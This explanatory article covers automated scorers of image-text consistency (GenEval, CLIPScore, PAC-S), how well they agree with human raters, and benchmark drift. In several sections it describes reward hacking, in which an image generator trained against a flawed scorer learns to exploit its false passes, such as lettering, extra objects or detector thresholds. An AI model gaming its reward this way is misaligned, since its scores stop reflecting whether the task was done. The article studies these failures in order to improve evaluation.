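# Automated scorers of image-text consistency and their reliability as reward signals

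## What human raters check, and what a scorer has to reproduce

An image and a text are consistent when what the text says about the image is true. People can usually judge this, but they are slow and expensive. Developers of image models need verdicts on thousands of images at a time, so they use automated scorers, programs that take an image and a text and return a number or a verdict in place of a human rater.

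Automated scorers fall into four families. An object detector finds the objects the text names, and fixed rules then check their number, colour and position. An embedding model turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers and measures how close they are. A captioning model describes the image, and another program compares that description with the text. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, answers questions about the image.

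An image generator might draw three images for the prompt "three cats to the left of a red bench". Image A matches the prompt exactly. Image B shows two cats but is otherwise correct. Image C also shows two cats, plus lettering that resembles the word "three". A careful person accepts A and rejects B and C. A false pass occurs when a scorer accepts a mismatch such as B, and a false fail occurs when it rejects a match such as A.

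### Consistency is not quality

How good an image looks has no bearing on whether it shows the right number of cats, but raters easily let one judgment influence the other. To prevent this, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, asked raters two separate yes/no questions, one about whether the image aligns with the prompt and one about whether its objects are well formed. They needed only the alignment answers and added the second question to keep judgments of quality out of them. Their instructions include a picture for the prompt "two dogs" in which one dog has two faces, which should get a yes for alignment and a no for quality. A well-drawn backpack on the wrong side of a sandwich should get a no for alignment and a yes for quality. A toothbrush hovering above a bus should get a yes for both, because the prompt asked for it and the image doesn't have to be realistic.

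Raters can favor one model on alignment and another on image fidelity. In *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024), raters compared images from an existing generator with images from the paper's modified version of it. On one prompt set, the modified version won on alignment in 32.5% of cases and lost in 28.5%, while on image fidelity it won in 37% and lost in 38%. The margins are small, so this is weak evidence about the two models, but it shows why asking only which image is "better" is not enough. Some scorers learn from people's answers to that kind of question, and *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) points out that such scorers combine looks, realism and consistency into one number.

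### Two directions

An image generator produces an image from a text, and a captioning model produces a text from an image. In principle one scorer can grade both, but their opportunities for evasion differ, because a captioning model can leave out parts of the image while an image generator has to deal with everything in the prompt.

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, dealt with this by giving every caption two scores from 1 to 5. Precision is whether the caption is true of the image, and recall is how much of the important content it covers. The caption "there is something on something" would get 5 for precision and 1 for recall. A caption that describes a beach scene fully but calls an otter a dog would get 3 for precision and 5 for recall. Their rules treat wrong counts as precision errors, so "three cats" is false of image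 B, while "some cats" is true but vague. Image-text consistency corresponds to precision alone, so a captioning model trained only for consistency can do well by writing very little.

### How researchers collect the labels

In the simplest protocol, raters give a single verdict on the whole image. The raters for *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) saw an image and a text and answered yes or no, after being told to imagine their own description of the image and compare it with the text. The rate of unanimous agreement varied between datasets and was lowest on DrawBench, a set of prompts for testing image generators. Graded scales are also common. For *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), three raters scored each pair on a five-point scale and then marked each element of the prompt as matching or not. Pairs whose scores differed by two points or more were rated again.

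A checklist goes further and breaks the prompt into atoms, each of which is one checkable element (an object, an attribute, a count or a relation). The running example has five atoms (three, cats, to the left of, red, bench). In a second study, Kamath and colleagues had raters fill in such a list word by word, and counted a prompt as correct only if every atom was. Image B would fail by this rule, although four of its five atoms are correct. The same set of images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a 2025 Google generator, got 84.4% of atoms right and 31.0% of whole prompts.

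Usually three or more people label each image and the majority decides. Kamath and colleagues did this for their whole-image study. They used only one rater per image for the checklists, after a pilot in which three raters all agreed on 91% of 200 cases.

The wording and format of the question also affect how far raters agree. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, had the same six people judge written words inside generated images in three ways. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A yes/no question gave 0.63, a graded scale 0.81, and a word-by-word check 0.89. With 30 prompts and six raters, the confidence intervals for the last two figures overlap, but the yes/no question still looks worse than the word-by-word check. On prompts about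 landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time. That fell to 2.5% once they had three reference photographs, so much of the apparent ambiguity in the images came from what the raters didn't know.

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much larger study with over 100,000 ratings, found that the rating protocol can even change which model comes last. On one of its prompt sets, Imagen had the lowest average when raters used a graded scale, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest when they answered yes/no questions about parts of the prompt. A claim that a scorer agrees with people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what those people were asked.

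### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of images on which the scorer and the raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be misleading. Suppose the raters judge 90 of 100 images correct. A scorer that accepts every image agrees with them on 90, and would do so even with no image as input. Another scorer catches 8 of the 10 mismatches but wrongly rejects 10 of the 90 correct images, so it agrees on 88. The second scorer has lower percent agreement, even though it is the only one of the two that can detect a mismatch.

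Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each says yes,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

For the scorer that always outputs yes, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. For the other scorer, $p_e$ is 0.756 and kappa is about 0.51.

Ghosh and colleagues, for example, found a kappa of roughly 0 for their scorer on prompts that name a single object, mainly because almost every image was correct. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite imbalance. It tested scorers on 600 generated images, many of them for prompts with a negation such as "a non-wooden bench", and the raters accepted only 34.3%. The vision-language model mPLUG matched the raters on 413 images, or 69%, but always answering "no" would have matched them on 66%. mPLUG's kappa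 was 0.16, and it rejected 170 of the 206 images that the raters accepted.

Many scorers return a number instead of a verdict, so they can be tested on whether they put images in the same order as people do. Rank correlation measures this agreement, most often as Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. Kendall's tau is the share of image pairs that the scorer and raters order the same way minus the share they order oppositely (ties need extra care). Spearman's rho correlates the images' positions in the two orderings, so an image placed very far from its position in the raters' ordering lowers it more. The choice of measure can change which scorer ranks higher. In the study by Elfatairy and colleagues, their own detector-based scorer led the best vision-language model on tau, 0.651 to 0.633, but trailed it on rho, 0.728 to 0.765. The similarity and preference scorers did far worse, with a tau of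 0.277 at best, though prompts with negations are a hard test for them.

AUROC is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A scorer that gives every image the same number gets 50%, the same as chance. AUROC needs no cut-off between pass and fail, and changing the share of correct images in the sample does not by itself change it. Because it needs no cut-off, it also doesn't show where to put one. A scorer that gives every correct image 0.99 and every mismatch 0.97 has an AUROC of 100%, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it passes every image.

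### What rater disagreement allows

The quality of the human labels limits how accurate a scorer can be shown to be. Ghosh and colleagues reported 83% agreement between scorer and raters, and the relevant comparison is the 88% agreement between pairs of raters.

A scorer can match human labels more often than two raters match each other, so rater agreement is not quite the strict ceiling it is often taken to be. Suppose that each rater independently gives the right answer 90% of the time. Two raters then agree on 82% of images (81% where both are right, 1% where both are wrong). A perfect scorer would match any single rater on 90% and the majority of three on about 97%. The ceiling therefore depends on whether the reference is one person or a vote, and it is higher than the rate at which two people agree. In a real case reported by Elfatairy and colleagues, a single rater reached a kappa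 of 0.656 against the majority of the other two. Their detector-based scorer reached 0.720 against the majority of all three, and the best vision-language model reached 0.743. They warn that this does not make either program more reliable than a human, because the vote of three is a less noisy target than the vote of two.

The arithmetic also holds only if raters make their mistakes independently. If a third cat sits half hidden behind the bench, all three raters may miss it, and a majority vote will not correct the error.

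The ceiling set by rater agreement also depends on the kind of claim. All three raters agreed on 88.3% of positive statements but only 70.2% of negated ones, even though Elfatairy and colleagues phrased every question positively. For "a non-wooden bench", for example, raters were asked whether the bench was wooden, and the correct answer was no.

### Three jobs for a scorer

A scorer may have to rank models by their average score, judge a single image, or serve as the reward in training. Doing well at ranking does not show that it can do the other two. Wiles and colleagues tested part of this by evaluating scorers on ordering models, choosing the better of two images, and rating one image. They found that a scorer could do well in one setting and worse in another.

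A scorer can rank generators correctly despite misjudging many individual images, because its errors can cancel. Suppose generator X gets 80% of its images right and generator Y gets 60%, and the scorer gives the wrong verdict on one image in five, whether the image is correct or not. It will pass 68% of X's images and 56% of Y's, which preserves the order but shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12. If the same scorer is used to filter individual images, the errors don't cancel, and one in five images is still misjudged.

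A scorer's ranking of two models is reliable only if the scorer errs about equally often on both, and it may not. Kamath and colleagues compared eight generators on the original prompts of GenEval, a 2023 benchmark with an automated scorer. Raters put Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first, and the scorer put it third. For captioning, Kasai and colleagues rated human-written captions above those of the best captioning model, 4.56 to 4.25, but CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with reference captions, gave the model the higher score, 141.8 to 111.5.

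A scorer has to meet further requirements when it is used for training. A reward is a number, assigned to each of the model's outputs, that training tries to increase. The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over its possible outputs. For the cat prompt, some images are likely and others very rare. Training shifts probability towards the outputs that earn a high reward.

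Suppose a scorer gives image A 0.90, image B 0.40 and image C 0.95, and C's score is too high because of its lettering. Suppose also that the untrained generator draws something like C once in ten thousand images. A validation study of 1,000 random images would most likely include no such image, so the scorer's agreement with people could look excellent. But C scores higher than A, so once the generator produces an image like C, training can make such images common. The agreement figure from before training was measured on a different distribution of images from the one the generator now produces.

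This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward by exploiting errors in the scorer while the property the reward was meant to measure fails to improve or gets worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used rewards for aesthetics, human preference and image-text alignment, and found that each pushed generators towards its own biases. None of them penalised structural defects in the images, which training kept producing.

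Interpreting that last finding requires distinguishing consistency from quality. If a generator learns to draw two dogs for "two dogs" but gives one of them two faces, the images have got worse, but a scorer that passes them has still judged consistency correctly. Passing image C, however, is a consistency error, because it still shows only two cats.

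## Object detectors as checkers

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects it finds. Each entry has a label such as "cat", a bounding box (an upright rectangle that fits tightly around the object) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Some detectors add a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. For image A, the list might hold three entries labelled "cat" and one labelled "bench".

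A classic object detector has a fixed set of labels and doesn't take the prompt as input. Ordinary code then compares the objects detected with those in the prompt. This makes the scorer easy to inspect, because every rejection comes with a reason, such as two cats detected instead of the three in the prompt. CHAIR, a metric for captions, uses the same kind of comparison to count the objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks.

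### GenEval step by step

GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, is the best-known scorer of this type. Ghosh and colleagues generated its 553 prompts from six templates: one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, one coloured object, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects with a colour each. The object names come from the 80 categories of COCO, a 2014 dataset of labelled photographs used to train most strong detectors. Each prompt comes with a machine-readable record of its contents (bicycle, count 1, red), so the scorer doesn't have to parse the prompt.

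GenEval detects objects with Mask2Former, trained on COCO. It keeps every object detected with a confidence above 0.3, then checks whether the required objects are among them. This is the only check for one-object and two-object prompts.

For counting prompts, the number of boxes must equal the number in the prompt, and the confidence threshold rises to 0.9. When an image holds several objects of one type, Mask2Former tends to return too many boxes, most with low confidence. Raising the threshold increased agreement with human raters (Cohen's kappa) from 0.37 to 0.65. Other prompts have no upper limit on the number of objects, so an image with three books and two laptops passes the check for "a photo of a book and a laptop".

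For position, GenEval compares the centres of the boxes. Let object A have its centre at $x_A$ and width $w_A$, and object B its centre at $x_B$ and width $w_B$. B is to the right of A if

$$x_B > x_A + c\,(w_A + w_B), \qquad c = 0.1,$$

and the rules for left, above and below follow the same pattern, with heights in place of widths for the vertical ones. Earlier scorers had no margin, so a single pixel could decide the verdict. People who look at two merged or overlapping objects usually say that neither is to the left of the other, and Ghosh and colleagues picked the value of $c$ that agreed best with them.

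Colour needs a second model, because detector labels don't include it. GenEval crops the image to the object's box, uses the mask to paint everything around the object grey, and passes the result to CLIP, a pair of networks from 2021 that map images and texts into one vector space so that matching pairs lie close together. CLIP compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red bench" for ten colours, and GenEval takes the closest phrase as the object's colour. On prompts with two coloured objects, giving CLIP the whole image produced a kappa of 0.01 with human raters, no better than chance, because both colours are in the picture and nothing ties either one to its object. Cropping and masking raised kappa to 0.49, compared with 0.65 between raters.

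An image passes only if every check succeeds. A generator's score is its pass rate on each task, averaged over the six tasks.

None of the templates combines a count, a position and a colour, but the same checks can run one after another on "three cats to the left of a red bench". In image A, the detector should return one bench and three cats, with confidences above 0.9 for the cats. If each cat is 100 pixels wide and the bench is 400, each cat's centre must be more than 50 pixels to the left of the bench's centre. If the cats meet that condition and CLIP then picks red for the masked bench, the image passes. Image B fails the count check.

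Image C fails there too. The lettering that resembles "three" matches none of the 80 categories, so it adds nothing to the count unless the detector mistakes it for a cat. Writing could still influence the colour step, which uses CLIP. If a generator painted the word "red" on a green bench, the word would lie inside the mask and stay in the crop.

### Agreement with people in 2023

For their human study, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images, five per image. A third of the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third came from IF-XL, another generator of the time, and a third were existing web images found by search. Raters listed the objects they recognised, then gave the number, colours and realism of each object in the prompt and, if the prompt had two objects, their relative position.

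The comparison scorer was CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the image. CLIPScore returns a number, so the study converted it into a verdict using the threshold that agreed best with the raters on each task, which gives CLIPScore some advantage. The table shows percent agreement.

| Task | Between raters | GenEval | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 99.0 | 95.3 | 98.6 |
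| Two objects | 87.2 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Counting | 90.1 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| One colour | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Position | 79.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Two coloured objects | 85.3 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| All | 87.8 | 83.4 | 79.8 |

GenEval's overall lead over CLIPScore in agreement with human raters is under four points, and it comes from counting, position and paired colours. The paper's text gives a 22-point lead on counting, but that figure fits an older CLIP model, not the one in the table. On the 860 images where all five raters agreed, GenEval matched them on 91% and CLIPScore on 87%. Subtracting those images from the total puts GenEval's agreement on the 340 disputed images at only about 64%.

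GenEval's 82% agreement with raters on position is weaker evidence than it seems, even though it exceeds the raters' agreement with one another, because generators in 2023 nearly always got positions wrong. By GenEval's own count, the three image sources passed 3%, 7% and 13% of position prompts. If the rated sample had similar pass rates, a program that rejected every position image would have agreed with the raters at least 75% of the time. There were also too few correct images to show much about how GenEval treats them.

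Ghosh and colleagues also published three kinds of failure:

- If an object has holes, the mask may include them, and CLIP then judges the colour of whatever is visible through them. A red bench with grass showing between its slats might come out green.
- Overlapping objects of the same type can end up in one merged box, so three cats huddled together may count as two.
- Clip art and other simple drawings differ from the photographs in COCO, and the detector misses objects in them.

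The categories themselves are a further limit, since GenEval can count people but not the fingers on their hands.

The position rule has its own problem, which Kamath and colleagues illustrate with "suitcase under a table". Suppose the table is 300 pixels tall and the suitcase, standing on the same floor, is 220. Their centres are 40 pixels apart vertically, but the margin is 0.1 × (300 + 220), or 52 pixels, so the image fails. An object standing on the floor under a table passes only if it is less than two-thirds as tall as the table, which is not a condition people apply when they judge whether something is "under" a table.

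All of these errors usually make a correct image fail, except the merged box, which could also hide an extra cat and let an incorrect image pass. In the 2023 results, GenEval also scored all three sources lower than the human raters did, with 0.35 against 0.42 for the web images, 0.50 against 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 0.61 against 0.72 for IF-XL. The human scores come from a smaller sample of images, so the comparison is rough, but GenEval seems to have been too strict from the beginning.

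### The 2025 audit

By December 2025, developers had reported GenEval scores for dozens of newer generators, often to claim gains of two or three points. Kamath and colleagues checked whether the scores could still be interpreted as they were in 2023. They generated one image per prompt with each of eight generators, then used six of them to generate a second set from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Raters provided 23,226 annotations.

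The table shows the results for the original prompts, in percent. The gap is the human score minus GenEval's. The last column is not from the audit; its calculation follows.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | Gap from a constant 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8 |
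| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 13 |

The gap is about three points or less for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, several times larger than the gains developers usually report. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to benchmark drift, in which a scorer stays fixed while the images change, so its scores match human judgments less closely.

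The audit reports only net gaps (false fails minus false passes), but its Gemini figures imply that at least 78% of GenEval's errors on Gemini's images were false fails. People rejected 6.9% of those images, so false passes can't exceed 6.9% of the total, and false fails exceeded false passes by 17.7 points. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion 2.1, where GenEval was slightly too lenient on balance.

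It is less clear that the detector has got worse at judging individual images. Suppose that a scorer wrongly rejects 15% of correct images and wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect ones, no matter which generator made them. If people accept a share $h$ of a generator's images, the gap is

$$h - \big[0.85\,h + 0.15\,(1-h)\big] = 0.15\,(2h - 1).$$

When half the images are correct, the two kinds of error cancel and the gap is zero. When all are correct, only false fails remain and the gap is 15 points. The last column of the table applies this formula and follows the measured gaps fairly closely. The 2023 study also found an error rate of about 15%. Much of the growth in the gap could therefore have arisen because generators improved, even if the detector's agreement on single images stayed the same. The audit doesn't report agreement image by image, so it can't separate the two explanations.

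The results for the longer prompts give better evidence of real drift. On these prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from each of the last four generators in the table. A constant error rate would give all four nearly the same gap. The measured gaps were 7.6 points for Qwen-Image, 9.0 for Bagel, 14.6 for Gemini and 15.7 for Flux.1-dev, a wider spread than chance would explain with 553 images each. GenEval's false-fail rate therefore varies by generator, which distorts its ranking. People ranked Flux.1-dev second among the six generators that received longer prompts, while GenEval ranked it fifth.

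The starting point also depends on the raters, which is another reason for caution. Human raters scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 57% in the 2023 study and 42.5% in the audit. The two studies used different questions and images, so neither figure is wrong, but the claim that GenEval used to match people closely holds better for one set of raters than for the other.

Two images from Bagel, a 2025 generator, show how the detector fails. For "a dining table", GenEval passed an image by Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a confidence of 0.91 but detected a bench instead of a dining table in Bagel's image. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. For "a toothbrush above a bus", Bagel put the toothbrush in the right place, but the detector labelled it a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the context caused the error, since COCO's toothbrushes are mostly in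 bathrooms or in people's hands, and its birds are in the sky.

This would explain why better generators can be penalized more. An image of a toothbrush in the sky matches the prompt exactly but is unlike anything in the detector's training photographs. The explanation is plausible but rests on examples. The audit did not test it directly by varying an object's setting while keeping the object the same.

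The benchmark also has almost no room left for improvement when people score the images. With the longer prompts, people rejected 3.3% of Gemini's images, while GenEval rejected 17.9%. A developer who raised that GenEval score by ten points would mostly be getting the detector to accept images that were already correct. Kamath and colleagues responded with harder prompts and a new scorer, Soft-TIFA, which queries a vision-language model about each atom.

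### What these errors would teach a generator

Neither GenEval paper trains a generator with the detector as a reward, so what follows is inferred from the errors above. Suppose a generator draws two correct images for "a dining table", one of a table surrounded by chairs and one of a bare table in an unusual style, and only the first earns a reward. Training would make the first kind more common and the second rarer, and the GenEval score would rise even though people would have accepted both. False fails of this type would narrow the generator's range towards COCO-style photographs of familiar objects in their usual places, without making its images incorrect.

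The position rule would also favor layouts with clear space between objects. In an image of a suitcase under a table, the suitcase would tend to become smaller, or to appear lower in the picture than the table instead of underneath it. If a user asked for clip art, the reward would conflict with the requested style.

Reward hacking could begin with false passes, and GenEval's rules allow some. The counting threshold is 0.9, so an image with three clear cats and a fourth that the detector reports at 0.8 would pass for "three cats". On prompts without a number, extra objects don't lower the score, so a generator that often forgets one of two objects could gain by drawing several of each. Prompts with a negation, such as "a street with no bench", reverse the effect of detector errors, so a missed bench causes a false pass.

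Choosing between methods by their detector score is a mild form of the same pressure. In *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025) built a method that steers a generator towards the right layout during generation, and used GenEval's position check to compare three versions. The version with the highest score, 0.78, tended to produce dull, neutral backgrounds, and they chose one that scored 0.70 and kept the scenery. Both versions put the objects in the right places, so the dull backgrounds reduced image quality but not consistency. A selection or training procedure that used only the score would have picked the version with dull backgrounds.

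### UniDet and graded scores

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses a detector called UniDet to check positions and counts from one to eight. Its prompts have a wider vocabulary than GenEval's and include frogs and rabbits, which COCO lacks. For "in front of", "behind" and "hidden by", it adds a model that estimates depth. "Hidden by" is hard for any detector to check, because a generator that follows the prompt well leaves less of the hidden object to detect.

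*InfSplign* (2025) describes the position score as comparing the centres of the two boxes along the axis on which they are further apart, and limiting how much the boxes may overlap. The score then combines the result with the detector's confidence in each object. If two cats are on a high wall, far above a bench and a little to its left, GenEval accepts both "left of" and "above", provided the cats are far enough left to clear its margin. The UniDet rule accepts only "above", because the vertical distance is larger.

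The choice of rule can change which method wins. Yiflach and colleagues compared their steering method with COMPASS, which retrains the generator on spatial data, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 for both. COMPASS scored higher on GenEval's position score (0.43 to 0.36), but the steering method scored higher on T2I-CompBench (0.278 to 0.254). The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so the geometry may not fully explain the reversal. The measured size of an improvement varies too. Steering raised Flux.1-dev's score from 0.20 to 0.61 on GenEval but only from 0.177 to 0.392 on T2I-CompBench.

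A graded score is appealing for training because a near miss can score higher than a complete failure. Huang and colleagues use their scores to select generated images for further training and to decide how much each one counts. But because the scores include the detector's confidence, two images with the same correct layout get different scores if the detector assigns higher confidence to the cats in one of them. A generator could then raise its reward by drawing more typical cats without improving the layout. This is also an inference, but the incentive is part of the score itself, whereas in GenEval an object only has to clear a threshold.

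### Detectors with an open vocabulary

An open-vocabulary detector takes a phrase and searches the image for whatever it names. Grounding DINO, a widely used example released in 2023, returns a box and a confidence for each region that matches the phrase. Some training procedures for image generators include it in their reward. The rest of the scorer can stay the same, since it still counts boxes and compares their centres.

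Yiflach and colleagues replaced GenEval's detector, which is limited to 80 categories, with CLIPSeg, a model that marks the pixels matching a phrase, so that they could score prompts about teapots, corgis and staplers. They then compared the new scorer with one author's judgments on prompts that specified several spatial relations at once. For three objects and two relations, the pass rates were 28% for the scorer and 29% for the author. For four objects and three relations, both were 12%, and for five objects and three relations, they were 10% and 7%. These rates are close, but false passes and false fails can cancel out in such averages.

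Open-vocabulary detectors may introduce a new kind of false pass. A detector with fixed labels compares "toothbrush" with "bird" for the object over the bus. An open-vocabulary detector that receives only the nouns in the prompt has no "bird" label, so it may label a bird-like shape as the toothbrush. Scorers could reduce this risk by adding distractor labels to the query.

Box-based rules can't check verbs, whatever the detector's vocabulary. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" both produce one dog box and one cat box, and the positions of the boxes don't show which animal is chasing the other. Huang and colleagues use vision-language models to check such relations instead. A larger vocabulary doesn't make counting easier either. A detector that can find corgis still has to separate overlapping ones, and a fixed confidence threshold still determines whether a half-hidden corgi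 is counted.

Malformed objects are a more complicated case. A detector may well return one confident box for a dog with two faces, which is the right answer for consistency. But if an object is so badly formed that people can't identify it, they reject the image for consistency too, as the audit's instructions require for an unrecognisable bear. GenEval would still accept a box labelled "bear" with a confidence of 0.35.

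Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) found in *DynEval* that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted images that people rate low, and that it often misjudges artistic styles. Their own evaluator scores consistency and quality together, so part of this criticism is about image quality, which GenEval was never meant to measure. On GenEval's images, they found rank correlations with human ratings of 0.475 for GenEval, 0.065 for CLIPScore and 0.604 for the question-based scorer from GenEval 2. GenEval's pass/fail verdicts can't reproduce the finer steps of a graded rating, which lowers its correlation, but the question-based scorer was still clearly ahead on the images GenEval's rules were written for.

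## Similarity scores from image and text embeddings

Scorers built on embeddings accept any text. They can score a prompt that mentions a teapot, which a detector with 80 categories has no label for, or an action, which rules about bounding boxes can't check. A scorer based on CLIP measures how closely CLIP's vectors (lists of numbers) for the image and the text point in the same direction. It gives only a single number, so a low score doesn't show whether a bench was the wrong colour or a cat was missing.

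### Contrastive training and CLIPScore

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$ combinations. For image vectors $v_i$, text vectors $t_i$ and a temperature $\tau$, which sets how much small differences in similarity matter, the loss is

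$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

The fractions are the probabilities of picking the right caption for image $i$ and the right image for caption $i$ from the batch.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a scorer for captions. They left CLIP's weights as they were and rescaled the similarity between the caption vector $c$ and the image vector $v$:

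$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0).$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero. "CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" reports no negative similarities, so the floor at zero rarely matters. The observed similarities ranged from about 0 to about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. A CLIPScore of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the caption is true. The method needs no human-written captions for comparison, and one consumer graphics card can score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute.

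### Agreement with ratings of captions

Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with human ratings on several existing datasets. In Flickr8K-Expert, experts gave 17,000 ratings from 1 (the caption is unrelated to the image) to 4 (it describes the image without errors). Flickr8K-CF has 145,000 yes/no judgments from crowdworkers on 48,000 image-caption pairs, and the human score for each pair is the share of "yes" answers. Composite has 12,000 ratings of captions for images from three photograph collections. The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100.

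| Scorer | Needs reference captions | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | yes | 30.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| CIDEr | yes | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.7 |
| SPICE | yes | 44.9 | 24.4 | 40.3 |
| ViLBERTScore-F | yes | 50.1 | – | 52.4 |
| CLIPScore | no | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 |
| PAC-S (2023) | no | 54.3 | 36.0 | 55.7 |

CLIPScore did better than every earlier metric in the comparison, even though the others had four or five reference captions to work from. In *VCRScore*, Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma (2024) had four people rate 600 image-caption pairs twice, three months apart, and found a tau of 0.63 among the ratings. The captions and the scale were different, but this gives a rough idea of how high tau could go, and CLIPScore doesn't look far behind on this kind of data.

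CLIPScore's agreement with human judgments depends heavily on the data, however. On Pascal-50S, where people choose the better of two captions, CLIPScore picked the same caption as the majority 99.3% of the time when both captions were human-written and one was wrong. When both were human-written and correct, it agreed with the majority 56.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Both captions in such a pair are consistent with the image, so the low figure is not a serious flaw in a consistency scorer. FOIL is a harder test that changes one noun phrase in a true caption, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". CLIPScore scored the true caption higher in 87.2% of cases. By 2021, then, there was good evidence that CLIPScore could detect a wrong object, which is most of what these datasets test. They provide much less evidence about whether it can detect a wrong count or a reversed relation.

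Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, improved on CLIPScore by changing the training pairs. Web captions often describe their images poorly, so the team continued CLIP's training on COCO, whose 120,000 images each have five human-written captions. They also generated a caption for every image with a captioning model and an image for every caption with Stable Diffusion. These served as extra correct matches, with small weights in the loss (0.1 for captions and 0.05 for images). The team trained only the last layer of each network, which projects into the shared space. The resulting scorer, PAC-S, beat CLIPScore by 1.6 to 3.1 points on the three datasets in the table.

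The added examples are all matches, with no near misses such as a caption with the wrong number, so it is not obvious how PAC-S could learn to detect them. Stable Diffusion also often gets counts and positions wrong, so some of the generated "matches" were presumably mismatches, which may be one reason a small weight worked best.

### Why image B scores close to image A

CLIP's loss hardly requires the text network to encode what is to the left of what, although the network receives the words in order and could in principle do so. Suppose the caption "three cats to the left of a red bench" has a similarity of 0.30 with its image, and every other caption in the batch has 0.15. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768 and its temperature of about 0.01, the right caption has a probability of 99%, and the loss for this image is about 0.01. Recognising cats and a bench is enough to achieve this. If the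 batch also contained the caption "two cats to the left of a red bench", also with a similarity of 0.30, the probability would drop to about one half, and training would have to separate the two similarities. Batches of web captions seldom contain such a pair.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this explanation by shuffling the words in every caption of two standard retrieval datasets. CLIP and similar models still found the right image for most captions, with only a marginal loss of accuracy. Cutting the images into pieces and shuffling the pieces gave similar results. A model can therefore do well at the task that contrastive training optimises while ignoring the order of the words in a caption.

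A toy model illustrates what this does to the cat images. Each vector is a sum of independent directions. The directions for "cat", "bench", "red" and "left of" each have weight 1, and the direction for the number has a weight of only 0.3 because the loss hardly depends on it. Image A contains only what the prompt describes, so its similarity with the prompt is 1. Image B has "two" in place of "three", and its similarity is 4/4.09, or 0.98. Adding a tree to the background of image A, as one more direction of weight 1, lowers its similarity to $\sqrt{4.09/5.09}$, or 0.90. The missing cat lowers the similarity by 0.02 and the tree lowers it by 0.10, even though the tree doesn't make the prompt any less true.

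Real embeddings are less tidy than this, and their similarities are much lower. The toy model also probably overstates CLIP's sensitivity to number, because "two" and "three" appear in similar captions and probably have overlapping directions, which would bring B closer still. The image embedding loses detail too, because the version of CLIP in CLIPScore shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. A third cat half hidden behind the bench may occupy only one or two of the 49 squares.

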